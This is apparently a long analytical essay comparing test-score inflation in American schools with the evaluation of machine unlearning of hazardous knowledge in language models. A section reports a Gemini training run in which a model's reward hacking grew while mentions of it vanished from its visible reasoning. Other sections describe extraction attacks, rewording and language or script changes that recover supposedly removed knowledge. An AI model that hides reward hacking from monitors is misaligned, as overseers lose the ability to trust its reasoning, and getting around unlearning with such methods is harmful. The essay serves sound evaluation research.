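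Harmless knowledge can disappear in the same way. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) searched for benign knowledge that unlearned models had lost and standard benchmarks had missed, first in topics that share keywords with the hazardous material and then in unrelated ones. Developers who use WMDP usually check what a model has kept with MMLU, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* notes that only a small fraction of MMLU's questions are about microbiology or cybersecurity. In Koretz's terms, the knowledge most at risk has almost no test weight, so the score for what the model keeps can be inflated too. One remedy that *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* tried is a loop that adds the lost knowledge to the retain set, unlearns again and searches for new holes. This loop would need the same outside check as one that removes knowledge.

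The target of inference is also harder to define for a model than for a school. Schools have published standards, although Koretz warns against confusing those with the target. An employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington hires people from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, and expects the same mathematics from all of them, whatever standards each place used to have. Similarly, an attacker doesn't care whether a useful technique appears in a benchmark. But researchers disagree about what removal is meant to achieve. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field overuses the term "machine unlearning", points out that WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed, and doesn't compare the model with one retrained without the data. A model that fails on plain questions may have lost enough if the aim is only to stop casual users who ask them. If the aim is to leave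 nothing for a determined attacker to extract, the same model falls well short and its score is badly inflated.

The largest difference is motive, because the education research centers on pressure on people. Its best-known summary is Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, which holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The pressure can be informal. Koretz notes that the first study to find score inflation took place in a district where teachers felt strongly pushed to raise scores but faced no tangible penalties.

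A removal score can be inflated without anyone intending it, and without the model understanding that it is being tested. Unlearning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters to reduce the training loss. That loss depends only on the data and the formula the developer chose. Suppose a model can reduce it either by losing a concept altogether or by losing the link between the concept and one way of asking about it. If both reduce the loss equally, nothing in the procedure favours removing the concept, and breaking the link may need a smaller change.

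Unlike the model, the developer has motives, which makes it a closer counterpart to the school. Koretz compares school accountability to what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which an employer can measure only part of a job and the employee neglects the rest. A developer who has promised the public a safe model is in much the same position as the employee. The developer chooses the targets and training settings and decides when to stop, and even one acting in good faith may well base all of these choices on the test score. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used WMDP results to pick settings.

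Koretz and Béguin don't think Campbell's law is a reason to give up on measuring performance, because a system with distortions can still do more good than harm. That seems right for removal too. In the ten-skill example, the loop removed 58% of the dangerous margin, which may be better than the alternatives. The danger is that someone releases the model believing the loop removed 94%.

### A penalty that fell on the wrong thing

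Google published a measured example of this detachment in October 2026, from a different kind of training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering. Reward hacking means earning credit in training without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else.

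Google's staff can read this reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating, so talk of shortcuts serves as an indicator of the shortcuts themselves. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| During the training run | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
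| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judging by the model's vocabulary, cheating fell by more than half during the run, but the solutions suggest that it became somewhat more common. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such talk.

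In the language of test weights, the target was how often the model cheated, but the penalty acted on how the model described what it was doing, an element with no importance to that target. This is close to coaching, but it happened by accident in a system with no reputation to protect, which suggests that score inflation doesn't need a motive. The indicator still had some value, since the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end of the run.

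The incident involved a penalty during ordinary training, not an attempt to remove knowledge, and it happened in a small run that was not part of any production model. The penalty also acted directly on the indicator, whereas UNCD-Agent's training used its test only to choose a topic. Google's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how far a removal score would drift.

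## How much inflation have audit tests found in schools?

Since about 1990, researchers have used audit tests to check the gains that American schools report. The gaps between the reported gains and those on the audit tests range from almost nothing to most of the reported gain, and researchers still disagree about how much of a gap to call inflation.

### A district that went back to its old test

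*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) is the best-known early study. It examined a large, poor urban school district in the United States that used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, which had had no reason to prepare for it for four years. The researchers call the old test C and the new one B because they had promised to keep the district and the tests anonymous.

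The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which divide a school year into ten months. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade, about when the district held its tests. In the official mathematics results, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986, fell to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B the next year, and recovered to 4.3 by 1990. But when Koretz and colleagues gave Test C again in 1990, the median school scored only 3.8, about four months below its 1986 level. After they adjusted for Test C's older and easier national norms, the 1990 gap between the two tests grew to about six months.

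They also compared the scores of pupils who took Test B and one other test in the same year:

| Second test | Pupils | Mathematics, compared with Test B | Reading, compared with Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions built to Test B's design | About 135 | 1 month lower, same percentile | 1 month and 2 percentile points lower |
| Same content as Test B, different question formats | 707 (mathematics), 620 (reading) | 7 months and 15 percentile points lower | 3 months and 7 percentile points lower |
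| Old Test C | About 750 | 7 months and 16 percentile points lower | Same in months, 4 percentile points lower |

The first row checks whether low effort could explain the low scores. Pupils had little reason to try hard on a test that researchers brought in, so Koretz and colleagues included a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. Pupils did almost as well on it as on the official version, although their scores had no consequences. The extra practice may have hidden some loss of effort, as Koretz and colleagues acknowledge, but probably not enough to explain a gap of seven months.

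In that row, the new mathematics questions detected almost none of the inflation that the other two tests revealed, presumably because preparation for Test B helped with any questions built to the same design. This is a problem for testing capability removal, because a developer who sets aside 500 questions from the language model that wrote the operational test is in effect using a parallel form.

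The test in the second row included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Such questions tend to be harder, which alone could have produced a gap. To allow for this, Koretz and colleagues first gave the test in two other districts, where pupils were not under pressure to do well on Test B, and used those results to convert the test's scores to Test B's scale.

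The evidence on reading was mixed. Scores fell by eight months when the district switched to Test B and had recovered by only one month by 1990, so there was hardly any gain to inflate. Results also varied widely between schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, including one that scored more than three years lower, while another five scored slightly higher on Test C.

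### Was it pressure or cheating?

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes nearly every part of this study. The study was a conference paper with preliminary results from one site, and nobody can repeat it while the district and the tests remain secret. Phelps sees no reason to expect the same score on two tests written by different people, especially after four years in which the curriculum may have changed. He also argues that if pupils did just as well on the parallel form, when nothing was at stake, perhaps nothing was at stake on the official test either. In a review of a later book by Koretz, Phelps writes that Koretz now admits the test was not high-stakes at all.

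The complaint about secrecy is fair. But a change of curriculum can't easily explain the second row of the table, because the researchers designed that test to match the district's current test and curriculum, and pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics. The disagreement about stakes is partly about what "stakes" means, since the pressure in this district was informal. The pressure was also on the teachers, so it isn't surprising that the eight-year-olds tried about equally hard on both versions.

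Phelps instead attributes inflated scores to schools cheating when nobody guards the test. His main evidence comes from John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who discovered in 1987 that every state was reporting elementary pupils above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a radio show's fictional town where all the children are above average. Districts bought and gave many of the tests themselves. In South Carolina, for example, teachers could look through the booklets before test day, and the state did not routinely change the questions from year to year. The state did guard its graduation exam closely.

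To test the idea, Phelps estimated inflation from how far a state's scores exceeded the national median, after allowing for its pupils' results on a separate national assessment. Inflation averaged 10.6 percentage points in 12 states with lax security and 8.9 points in six states with tight security, a small difference between small groups. When Phelps analysed several factors together in only 20 states, security had no significant effect, and the estimate linked tighter security to slightly more inflation. He calls this a poor test of the cheating explanation because he had no direct measure of cheating, and some states may have described the security of a different test. The explanation remains plausible but unproven. His data also don't support the idea that high stakes elsewhere in a state's testing programme inflate scores on its low-stakes tests. If anything, states with high-stakes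 tests had less inflation.

How to prevent inflation depends on its cause. If scores are inflated because teachers have seen the questions, keeping the questions secret should help. A developer can similarly keep test questions out of the forget set. Secrecy does much less against reallocation and coaching, because teachers need only a good idea of what the test is like to do either.

### State tests against a national one

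In later studies, the audit test was mostly the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than an ordinary exam. Trained administrators give the test instead of the pupils' own teachers, and no pupil or school receives a score. Ho and Polikoff call it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because the public can see how each state did.

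Kentucky was an early case. By 1995 the state was paying bonuses to teachers in schools that met improvement targets on its tests, and it paid $26 million that year. Education Week reported that a review panel had found a mismatch between pupils' gains on those tests and changes in their performance on other measures. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) then examined whether the gains were real. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, a later summary of research published in Education Next, the economist Brian Jacob writes that Kentucky's gains were substantially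 larger on the state's test than on NAEP.

Kentucky also had a problem with the audit test itself. NAEP excluded some pupils with disabilities, and it was unclear whether the state's rise in reading scores between 1994 and 1998 would remain after accounting for them. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a second analysis concluded it did. However, the researcher estimated the excluded pupils' scores from similar pupils' results on Kentucky's own reading test, so the audit result depended partly on the test it was supposed to check.

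Texas had the most celebrated gains of the 1990s, on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on TAAS and NAEP in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle to about the 54th percentile.) Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. The smallest gain on TAAS was about twice the largest gain on NAEP.

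Results in fourth-grade mathematics were more encouraging. Texas pupils made NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, so they had clearly learned some mathematics. Their TAAS gains over an overlapping period were even larger.

The two tests also showed different gaps between white and black pupils. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On TAAS, it was about half that size and shrinking fast. A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference, since some pupils already had almost perfect TAAS scores. Klein and colleagues think intensive preparation could plausibly explain the rest, but they did not test this directly.

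In a smaller study in the same report, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests in mathematics and science. Klein and colleagues compared the schools' average scores. Averages on the three other tests agreed well with one another (correlations of 0.71 to 0.88) but had little or no relation to averages on TAAS (−0.07 to 0.21). A school's average in TAAS mathematics was closely related to its average in TAAS reading (0.85) but had almost no relation to its average on another mathematics test (0.02). The schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

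Texas already used one of the remedies for cheating by writing new TAAS questions every year, although teachers still gave the test to their own classes. The state published the questions after each test, and Klein and colleagues point out that the new ones closely resembled the old ones in format and content.

### When a difference between tests is legitimate

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects to the Texas study on the grounds that Texas wrote TAAS to match its own curriculum, so pupils who learned that curriculum would naturally improve more on TAAS than on a more general test. Klein and colleagues had anticipated this and asked how different reading and mathematics could really be in Texas. Their reply is good when the difference in gains between the two tests is very large, but less convincing when it is small. The objection also doesn't readily explain why the score gap between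 black and white pupils grew on one test and shrank on the other.

In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. He then examined content more directly by comparing individual questions from TAAS and NAEP. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-response questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain why TAAS scores had risen faster. Differences in the skills and formats on the two tests explained the faster rise for fourth-graders but not for eighth-graders.

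The fourth-grade result could mean that Texas deliberately taught skills that NAEP gave less weight, or that schools neglected everything that TAAS left out. Both would produce the same pattern in the questions, so knowing where the gains are doesn't settle whether they are inflation, which depends on what people use the score to conclude.

Inflation was hard to measure in Chicago. In 1996 the city began to require pupils in certain grades to pass a commercial test before moving up, and threatened low-scoring schools with reorganisation. By 2000, scores on that test were about 0.3 standard deviations above the earlier trend in mathematics and 0.2 above it in reading. Pupils also took a state test that carried no such penalties. Over the whole decade, scores rose about equally on both tests, so the gains look real. But the improvement on the state test had begun before the new policy, at least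 in third and sixth grade, and did not speed up after it. Compared with those earlier trends, the policy raised scores mainly on the test with penalties, so most of its effect looks like inflation.

Jacob accepts neither conclusion. One test emphasised calculation and the other problem-solving, and pupils' effort may have changed on both. Klein and colleagues had argued that low effort on NAEP shouldn't affect measured gains, because it would be about equally low every year. That argument seems reasonable for a stable testing system but weaker for Chicago, where pupils may have started trying harder on one test and stopped caring about the other.

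On the pressured test, the share of right answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on calculation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Jacob argues that such gains can still be worthwhile, since a child who gets better at adding fractions has learned something useful. Narrow removal of dangerous knowledge is probably less useful to an AI developer than a narrow gain is to a school, because an attacker may need only the one technique that the training missed.

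Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept much of this criticism. They conclude that comparing trends on two tests is useful on its own only when the trends differ very widely. Otherwise, researchers have to find out which parts of a subject improved and whether those are the parts people care about.

### Two watches

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of state tests with NAEP. It covers reading and mathematics in fourth and eighth grade across all 50 states and Washington, DC. It excludes the pandemic years and any case where a state had changed its test, which leaves 628 pairs of two-year trends between 2009 and 2024.

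State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.045 standard deviations every two years, or 0.049 after 2015. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The gap is smaller than the figure of about 0.08 that reardon and colleagues cite from two earlier studies, one of them Jacob's. Even a gap this small can change the direction of a trend. After 2015, scores rose by an average of 0.041 standard deviations every two years on state tests but fell by 0.008 on NAEP.

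Part of any such gap in a single state is noise. For each state, grade and subject, NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils, and a different sample might have given a different trend. The model in *Two Watches* treats every measured trend as the true trend plus an error:

measured trend = true trend + error.

Because researchers can estimate the size of the sampling errors, they can work out how much of the variation among states is real. The share that is real is the reliability:

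reliability = variance of true trends / (variance of true trends + variance of errors).

A reliability of 1 would mean no error. Two-year NAEP trends had a reliability of 0.49 over the whole period and 0.38 after 2015, so most of the recent variation among states' trends was error. State tests, which nearly every pupil takes, had a reliability of about 0.99 in the same model.

The results varied considerably from one period to the next:

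| Years | Pairs of trends | State gain minus NAEP gain | Reliability of NAEP trend | Correlation of true trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 133 | 0.056 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2011–13 | 142 | −0.001 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2013–15 | 26 | 0.085 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 2015–17 | 105 | 0.040 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 2017–19 | 93 | 0.055 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 2022–24 | 129 | 0.052 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

In 2011–13 there was no average gap. The largest gap, in 2013–15, is based on only 26 pairs, because many states were replacing their tests. Theories of inflation predict the biggest gaps soon after a state introduces a new test, while teachers are learning what to expect. The table doesn't clearly support this, since the gap was smaller in 2015–17, just after many of those changes, than in 2017–19.

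The abstract gives the correlation between the two kinds of trend as 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, while the introduction gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9. The difference depends on how much error one assumes in the state tests. The lower figures leave out linking error, which arises when a state puts a new year's test on the same scale as the previous one. Random error makes two trends look less alike than they are, so assuming more of it raises the estimate of the underlying correlation. With the largest linking error that reardon and colleagues tried, the correlation since 2015 rose from 0.61 to 0.87, while the reliability of state trends fell to 0.48. The average gap stayed at about 0.05 throughout.

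They don't call the whole gap inflation, because some of it could come from states successfully teaching their own standards. The gap could also understate inflation if preparing for a state's test raises NAEP scores without improving pupils' wider knowledge.

The typical error in one state's two-year NAEP trend was 0.046 standard deviations, about as large as the average gap. Researchers therefore can't reliably detect an average amount of inflation from a single state's NAEP comparison. They can detect it only across hundreds of comparisons, where errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

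Surprisingly, the state tests turned out to be useful for predicting NAEP trends, despite being too optimistic. The method is to start from the average NAEP trend and adjust it by a fraction of how far the state's own trend departs from the state average. With the figures since 2015, that fraction is about 0.22. Suppose a state reports a gain of 0.141, which is 0.10 above the average for state tests. The predicted NAEP change is

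−0.008 + 0.22 × 0.10 ≈ 0.014,

or about a tenth of the gain the state reported. Predictions of this kind had a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.046 for NAEP's own measurements, and combining both sources reduced it to 0.022. So an inflated test can still provide good information, but only after researchers have learned from many earlier comparisons how much to discount it.

### Auditing a model instead of a school

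Developers of test-and-unlearn loops have no such history to learn from, and they can't use the school figures, because a discount estimated from American fourth- and eighth-graders has no known relation to how an unlearned model will do on new questions about cyberattacks. But it seems likely that, as in schools, a gain on the test used to guide the work will often shrink on another test, by an amount that nobody can predict from the first test alone.

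Noise will be a problem for model audits too. If a model scores around 60% on 100 held-out questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 5 percentage points. An audit of that size could easily detect inflation of 30 points but would probably miss inflation of 5 points.

In other ways a model is easier to audit than a school. A developer can save a copy at every stage and give each one both tests, while anyone auditing a school has to worry that different pupils have enrolled or that some have stopped trying. Getting permission may be the harder problem, since developers of unreleased models can refuse an audit as easily as school officials can. One district withdrew from the 1991 study a few weeks before testing because it feared political damage if anyone identified it. Koretz told Education Week in 2008 that state officials had often turned him and other researchers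 away when they asked to check whether gains were real.

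## Does removal carry over to questions and formats that were not used in training?

Anyone can often audit unlearning without permission, by downloading an open model, training it to unlearn something and asking it new questions. But researchers have often tested unlearned models on the same examples they used for training. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked eight benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Five used the same examples for training and testing. The other three kept some training and test examples separate, but none did so fully for both the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep.

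Chew and colleagues' own benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept belongs entirely to either the forget set or the retain set. They then split each concept's examples, using five images for training and ten for testing. The test questions cover the same facts as the training questions, but with different wording and pictures.

If unlearning has carried over, the model should do about equally well on the training and test groups. Two gaps measure whether it does:

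forget gap = accuracy on forget-test − accuracy on forget-training

retain gap = accuracy on retain-training − accuracy on retain-test

Suppose a model recognises Tokyo Tower in 10% of the training photographs and 40% of the new ones. The forget gap is 30 points, and a developer who looked only at the training photographs would overstate the removal by that much. A positive retain gap also makes a method look better than it is, because the model has kept less knowledge than the training examples suggest.

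Chew and colleagues found both gaps, and they were much wider when the concept appeared in a picture than when the question named it. This is probably because photographs of Tokyo Tower differ in viewpoint, background and style, while a text question about the tower nearly always contains its name. A model can therefore unlearn a handful of photographs and still recognise the tower in others.

They also chose each method's training settings without looking at the test groups, which satisfies both conditions for a held-out test. The settings strongly affected how the methods ranked. At a low learning rate, where each training step changes the model only slightly, RMU clearly beat KL Min, which seemed to do nothing. At a rate five times higher, KL Min won by a wide margin. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks had used one shared configuration for every method. When they searched for settings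 separately for each of nine methods, two of the oldest and simplest ranked first, one on each of the two models tested. One of these was gradient ascent with retain training. A newer method, MANU, had beaten it on an earlier benchmark but ranked sixth and fifth here.

Six of the eight benchmarks also teach the model the facts that it will later unlearn, most of them invented. Chew and colleagues found that such planted knowledge disappears much faster than knowledge from a model's original training, and they offer a mathematical reason. Suppose unlearning must lower the forget score by γ, and moving the model's parameters by one unit can lower it by at most K. The parameters then have to move a distance of at least γ/K. With planted facts, a developer can in principle return the parameters to where they were before the planting, at no cost. With original knowledge, Chew and colleagues assume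 that moving a distance *d* improves the retained knowledge by at most ε₀*d* and damages it by at least μ*d*²/2. The net loss of retained knowledge is then at least

μγ² / 2K² − ε₀γ / K,

which is above zero whenever γ/K is greater than 2ε₀/μ. They acknowledge that the damage term is a strong assumption, so this doesn't prove that removal always does harm. But it does suggest caution about good results on planted facts.

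### The same knowledge in another form

GEMMU tests each concept with both picture questions and text-only questions. RMU cut the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, on held-out picture questions from 74.86% to 4.54%, but its accuracy on text questions about the same concepts fell only from 79.89% to 74.11%. RMU had removed the connection between the pictures and the model's knowledge of the concepts, but left nearly all of that knowledge in place. On a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, picture accuracy fell from 88.82% to 2.48% and text accuracy only from 86.32% to 83.91%.

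Testing on new pictures alone would not have revealed this, since the 4.54% comes from pictures that were not used in RMU training. That score is also far below chance, so it can't be used to measure lost knowledge. Gradient ascent with retain training did remove the knowledge in both forms, with scores falling to 4.33% with pictures and zero in text. But it also cut LLaVA's accuracy on pictures of things it should still recognise from 72.29% to 48.49%.

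Text models show the same weakness. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to remove 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a small Llama model. They trained it on direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. They then tested it with direct questions in new wording, indirect questions that replaced the name with a description such as "the disaster of January 1986", and reverse questions that gave the fact and asked which event or shuttle it belonged to. Anthropic's Claude wrote the training variants and Google's Gemini wrote the test variants, so that a model couldn't pass by learning one writer's style. A fact counted as known if any version of the question elicited it.

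| Method | Facts known from direct questions | From direct or indirect questions | From reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% |

RMU appeared to have removed all but one of the 25 facts when the model was tested only with direct questions, but adding indirect questions revealed that 20 remained. The 100% score on reverse questions may overstate what remained, because NASA has lost only two shuttles and the answers are easier to guess. Guessing can't easily explain the result on indirect questions, though. RMU's effect also seems to depend on capitalization. It disrupted the model's answers wherever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, even in questions unrelated to the disaster, but not where "challenger" was in lower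 case.

Removal can carry over much better than this. Peleg and colleagues designed JensUn++, which trains the model to give a coherent refusal. When they used it to remove four topics in turn, with broader training data that included reverse questions, the share of facts the Llama model still knew fell from 95% to 3%. It stayed at 3% when they added test questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other approaches that they had kept out of both training and tuning. Broader data also helped most of the other methods. NPO's score on reverse questions fell from 92% to zero, although its training data now included such questions. RMU's fell only from 100% to 96%.

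A change of language can be enough to undo the effect. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models invented and real facts in one language, made them unlearn the facts in that language, and tested them in up to 174 combinations of language and script. They measured what was left as

R = (p_unlearned − p_never) / (p_before − p_never),

where each p is the probability a model gives to the right answer. The three models are the unlearned one, one that never trained on the facts, and the one from before unlearning. R is 0 if the model behaves as though it had never learned the facts, and 1 if unlearning has achieved nothing.

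RMU brought R to about zero in the language of training. When both the question and the answer were in another language, R averaged about 0.37 and was 0.75 in the worst language. Removal reached 90% in only 18% of the other languages. It also depended on the alphabet. After one model unlearned a fact with Hindi questions in Roman letters, the probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script. These were planted facts, which should have been easy to remove.

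Similar tests go back at least to *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), which reworded questions, translated them or put solved examples in front of them. It reported accuracy gains of up to 1,750%, but that figure comes from a Llama model whose score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8% when they were translated into Farsi, which is still worse than guessing. Doshi and Stickland had selected versions of the models that scored below 20%, so many of these models were refusing to answer or producing nonsense. There is better evidence that the same model kept the knowledge. Before any rewording, it got 51.4% of the questions it did answer right, compared with 46.6% on the whole test before unlearning. The biology score of a Llama model unlearned with the same method also rose from 3.0% to 37.4% in Hindi, which is well above chance.

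### When the model has to write the answer

A written answer is much harder to guess than one of four choices. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, forthcoming 2027) compared the two formats for 12 unlearning methods on WMDP. A separate model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one.

The original Llama-3-8B passed this test on 70% of the questions. Its multiple-choice score was 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU. Its written answers passed on 2% of questions after NPO, 16% after RMU, and 38% after ELM, a method that steers the model towards answering like a novice. The numbers shifted somewhat with two other judging models, but the order of these three methods stayed the same. There is no score for a model that never knew the material, so it's unclear how far above zero such a model would score.

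NPO's 2%, apparently the best result of the three, may have little to do with lost knowledge. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the NPO model picks the wrong letter when offered choices and repeats "@nate" over and over when asked to write. The probabilities the models gave to the answer letters help explain this. NPO had pushed all four down to similarly low values, while RMU had mainly changed their order.

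In a repeat of the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, NPO and RMU again had similar scores on WMDP (36% and 32%) and MMLU (72% and 76%). On school mathematics problems, which required a written solution, the RMU version scored 90% and the NPO version scored zero. A developer using only multiple-choice tests would have considered the two methods about equally good at removing dangerous knowledge and keeping general knowledge.

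*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* keeps WMDP's four-choice questions but adds deliberate attempts to extract the answers. These surround a question with material designed to get past the unlearning, and the most effective ones generally need full access to the model. For each model, the benchmark reports the highest score that any of the attempts achieved. It also adds "boundary" questions, which are safe but close to the hazardous topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted the WMDP questions into 25 topics for each of two subjects, biology and cybersecurity, and wrote four boundary questions per topic. Here are some of the biology results, in per cent:

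| Model and method | WMDP | WMDP, best extraction attempt | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |

The three unlearned versions of Llama scored within 2.4 points of each other on the ordinary test. On that test, OrthoGrad seems to have removed about 95% of the model's margin over guessing, but the best extraction attempt restored about 85% of the original margin. The differences were smaller in cybersecurity, where the models had less knowledge to begin with.

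The researchers had chosen the settings for these three versions by looking for the largest drop in WMDP score with the least damage to MMLU. WMDP was therefore an operational test in this experiment, and the extraction attempts were a kind of audit. The gap between their results includes the effect of the attack as well as score inflation, because the extraction attempts used the same questions under hostile conditions.

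The Llama version trained with RMU resisted extraction best, which the researchers interpreted as robust erasure. But this version lost 20 points on MMLU and answered only 26 of the 100 boundary questions correctly, so it may have resisted extraction because its general abilities were badly damaged. When the researchers placed example questions and answers before each biology question, the RMU and SimNPO versions repeatedly scored exactly 24.67%, which would make sense if both models chose the same letter every time.

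### Harmless knowledge that fixed tests miss

A general exam can miss much of the damage that boundary questions detect. On Zephyr, RMU lowered the MMLU score by about one point and the score on biology boundary questions by 51 points. The boundary questions have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity ones, but only language models checked the biology ones. Llama's perfect score before unlearning also suggests that they are easier than the PhD level the researchers asked for, or that the answer choices contain clues. Neither weakness explains Zephyr's drop from 98 correct answers before unlearning to 47 afterwards.

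Peleg and colleagues found the same pattern around their Challenger facts. After RMU training on direct questions alone, the model's general knowledge score fell only slightly, from 86% to 84%, but its score on other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to zero.

Some of this damage appears only when a prompt contains both harmless and forbidden material. When Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) combined a question that models should no longer be able to answer with one they should, the answers contained much less of the knowledge the models should have kept. They also replaced wrong options in ordinary exam questions with terms from the unlearned material. The right answer was still among the options, but some unlearned models now chose at random or got it wrong.

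Fixed questions can reveal only the damage that their writers thought to test for. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* used newly generated questions instead. For knowledge close to the forbidden material, a language model wrote harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. For more distant knowledge, the researchers trained another model to write questions, rewarding it most when the unlearned model replied with gibberish. They kept only the questions that earned the top reward, then removed invalid ones, near-duplicates and any that could be answered from the forget set.

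In the headline results, 75.2% of the nearby questions and 98.7% of the distant ones drew very poor answers, which a grading model scored 1 out of 10. Each figure is the worst among four unlearning methods, and the two figures come from different methods. For nearby questions, the other three methods had rates of 32% to 46%. The 98.7% is for RMU and is based on only 75 questions.

Neither figure is the failure rate that an ordinary user would see. The distant questions were included because an unlearned model had failed on them, so a failure rate near 100% is almost guaranteed. The rate on the nearby questions is more informative because the researchers wrote them without looking at any model's answers, but they cover only topics next to the forbidden ones. The search does show that these failures exist and that standard tests miss them. On the distant questions for RMU, the original model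 averaged 7.7 out of 10 and the unlearned model scored 1.04, yet the two were only about one point apart on MMLU.

### What new questions can detect

What we can learn from a held-out question depends on how it differs from the training data. The simplest way to get held-out questions is to set aside part of an existing test. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) randomly splits the questions in each WMDP subject, using 80% for different stages of unlearning and 20% for the final test. This can show whether a model has lost more than its answers to particular questions. But a random split gives both parts the same topics and format, so it would miss most reallocation and coaching. The final test is also small, with only about 255 biology questions, so a biology score near 27% would have a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

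Questions in a new form can reveal the counterpart of coaching, as the results with text, indirect questions and other languages did. They are less useful for detecting reallocation, because they can still cover the same content as the training data. GEMMU's forget-test pictures show the same people and landmarks as its training pictures, and all of Peleg and colleagues' Challenger questions concern the same 25 facts. Checking whether a developer has missed a dangerous skill altogether requires questions about skills that the forget data didn't cover.

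WMDP partly tests this by accident, because many of its questions are about things never mentioned in the text that researchers normally use as the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether that text shared any keyword of at least seven letters with each correct answer. It found one for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of those matches were coincidental. If a model still answers questions that the text doesn't cover after unlearning it, the forget data may be at fault, not the unlearning method.

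None of these studies tests a full test-and-unlearn loop like UNCD-Agent, so they can't show whether a loop makes removal carry over better or worse. They do show that removal often fails to carry over even without one. Even if removal carried over to every kind of new question, further training might still bring the knowledge back.

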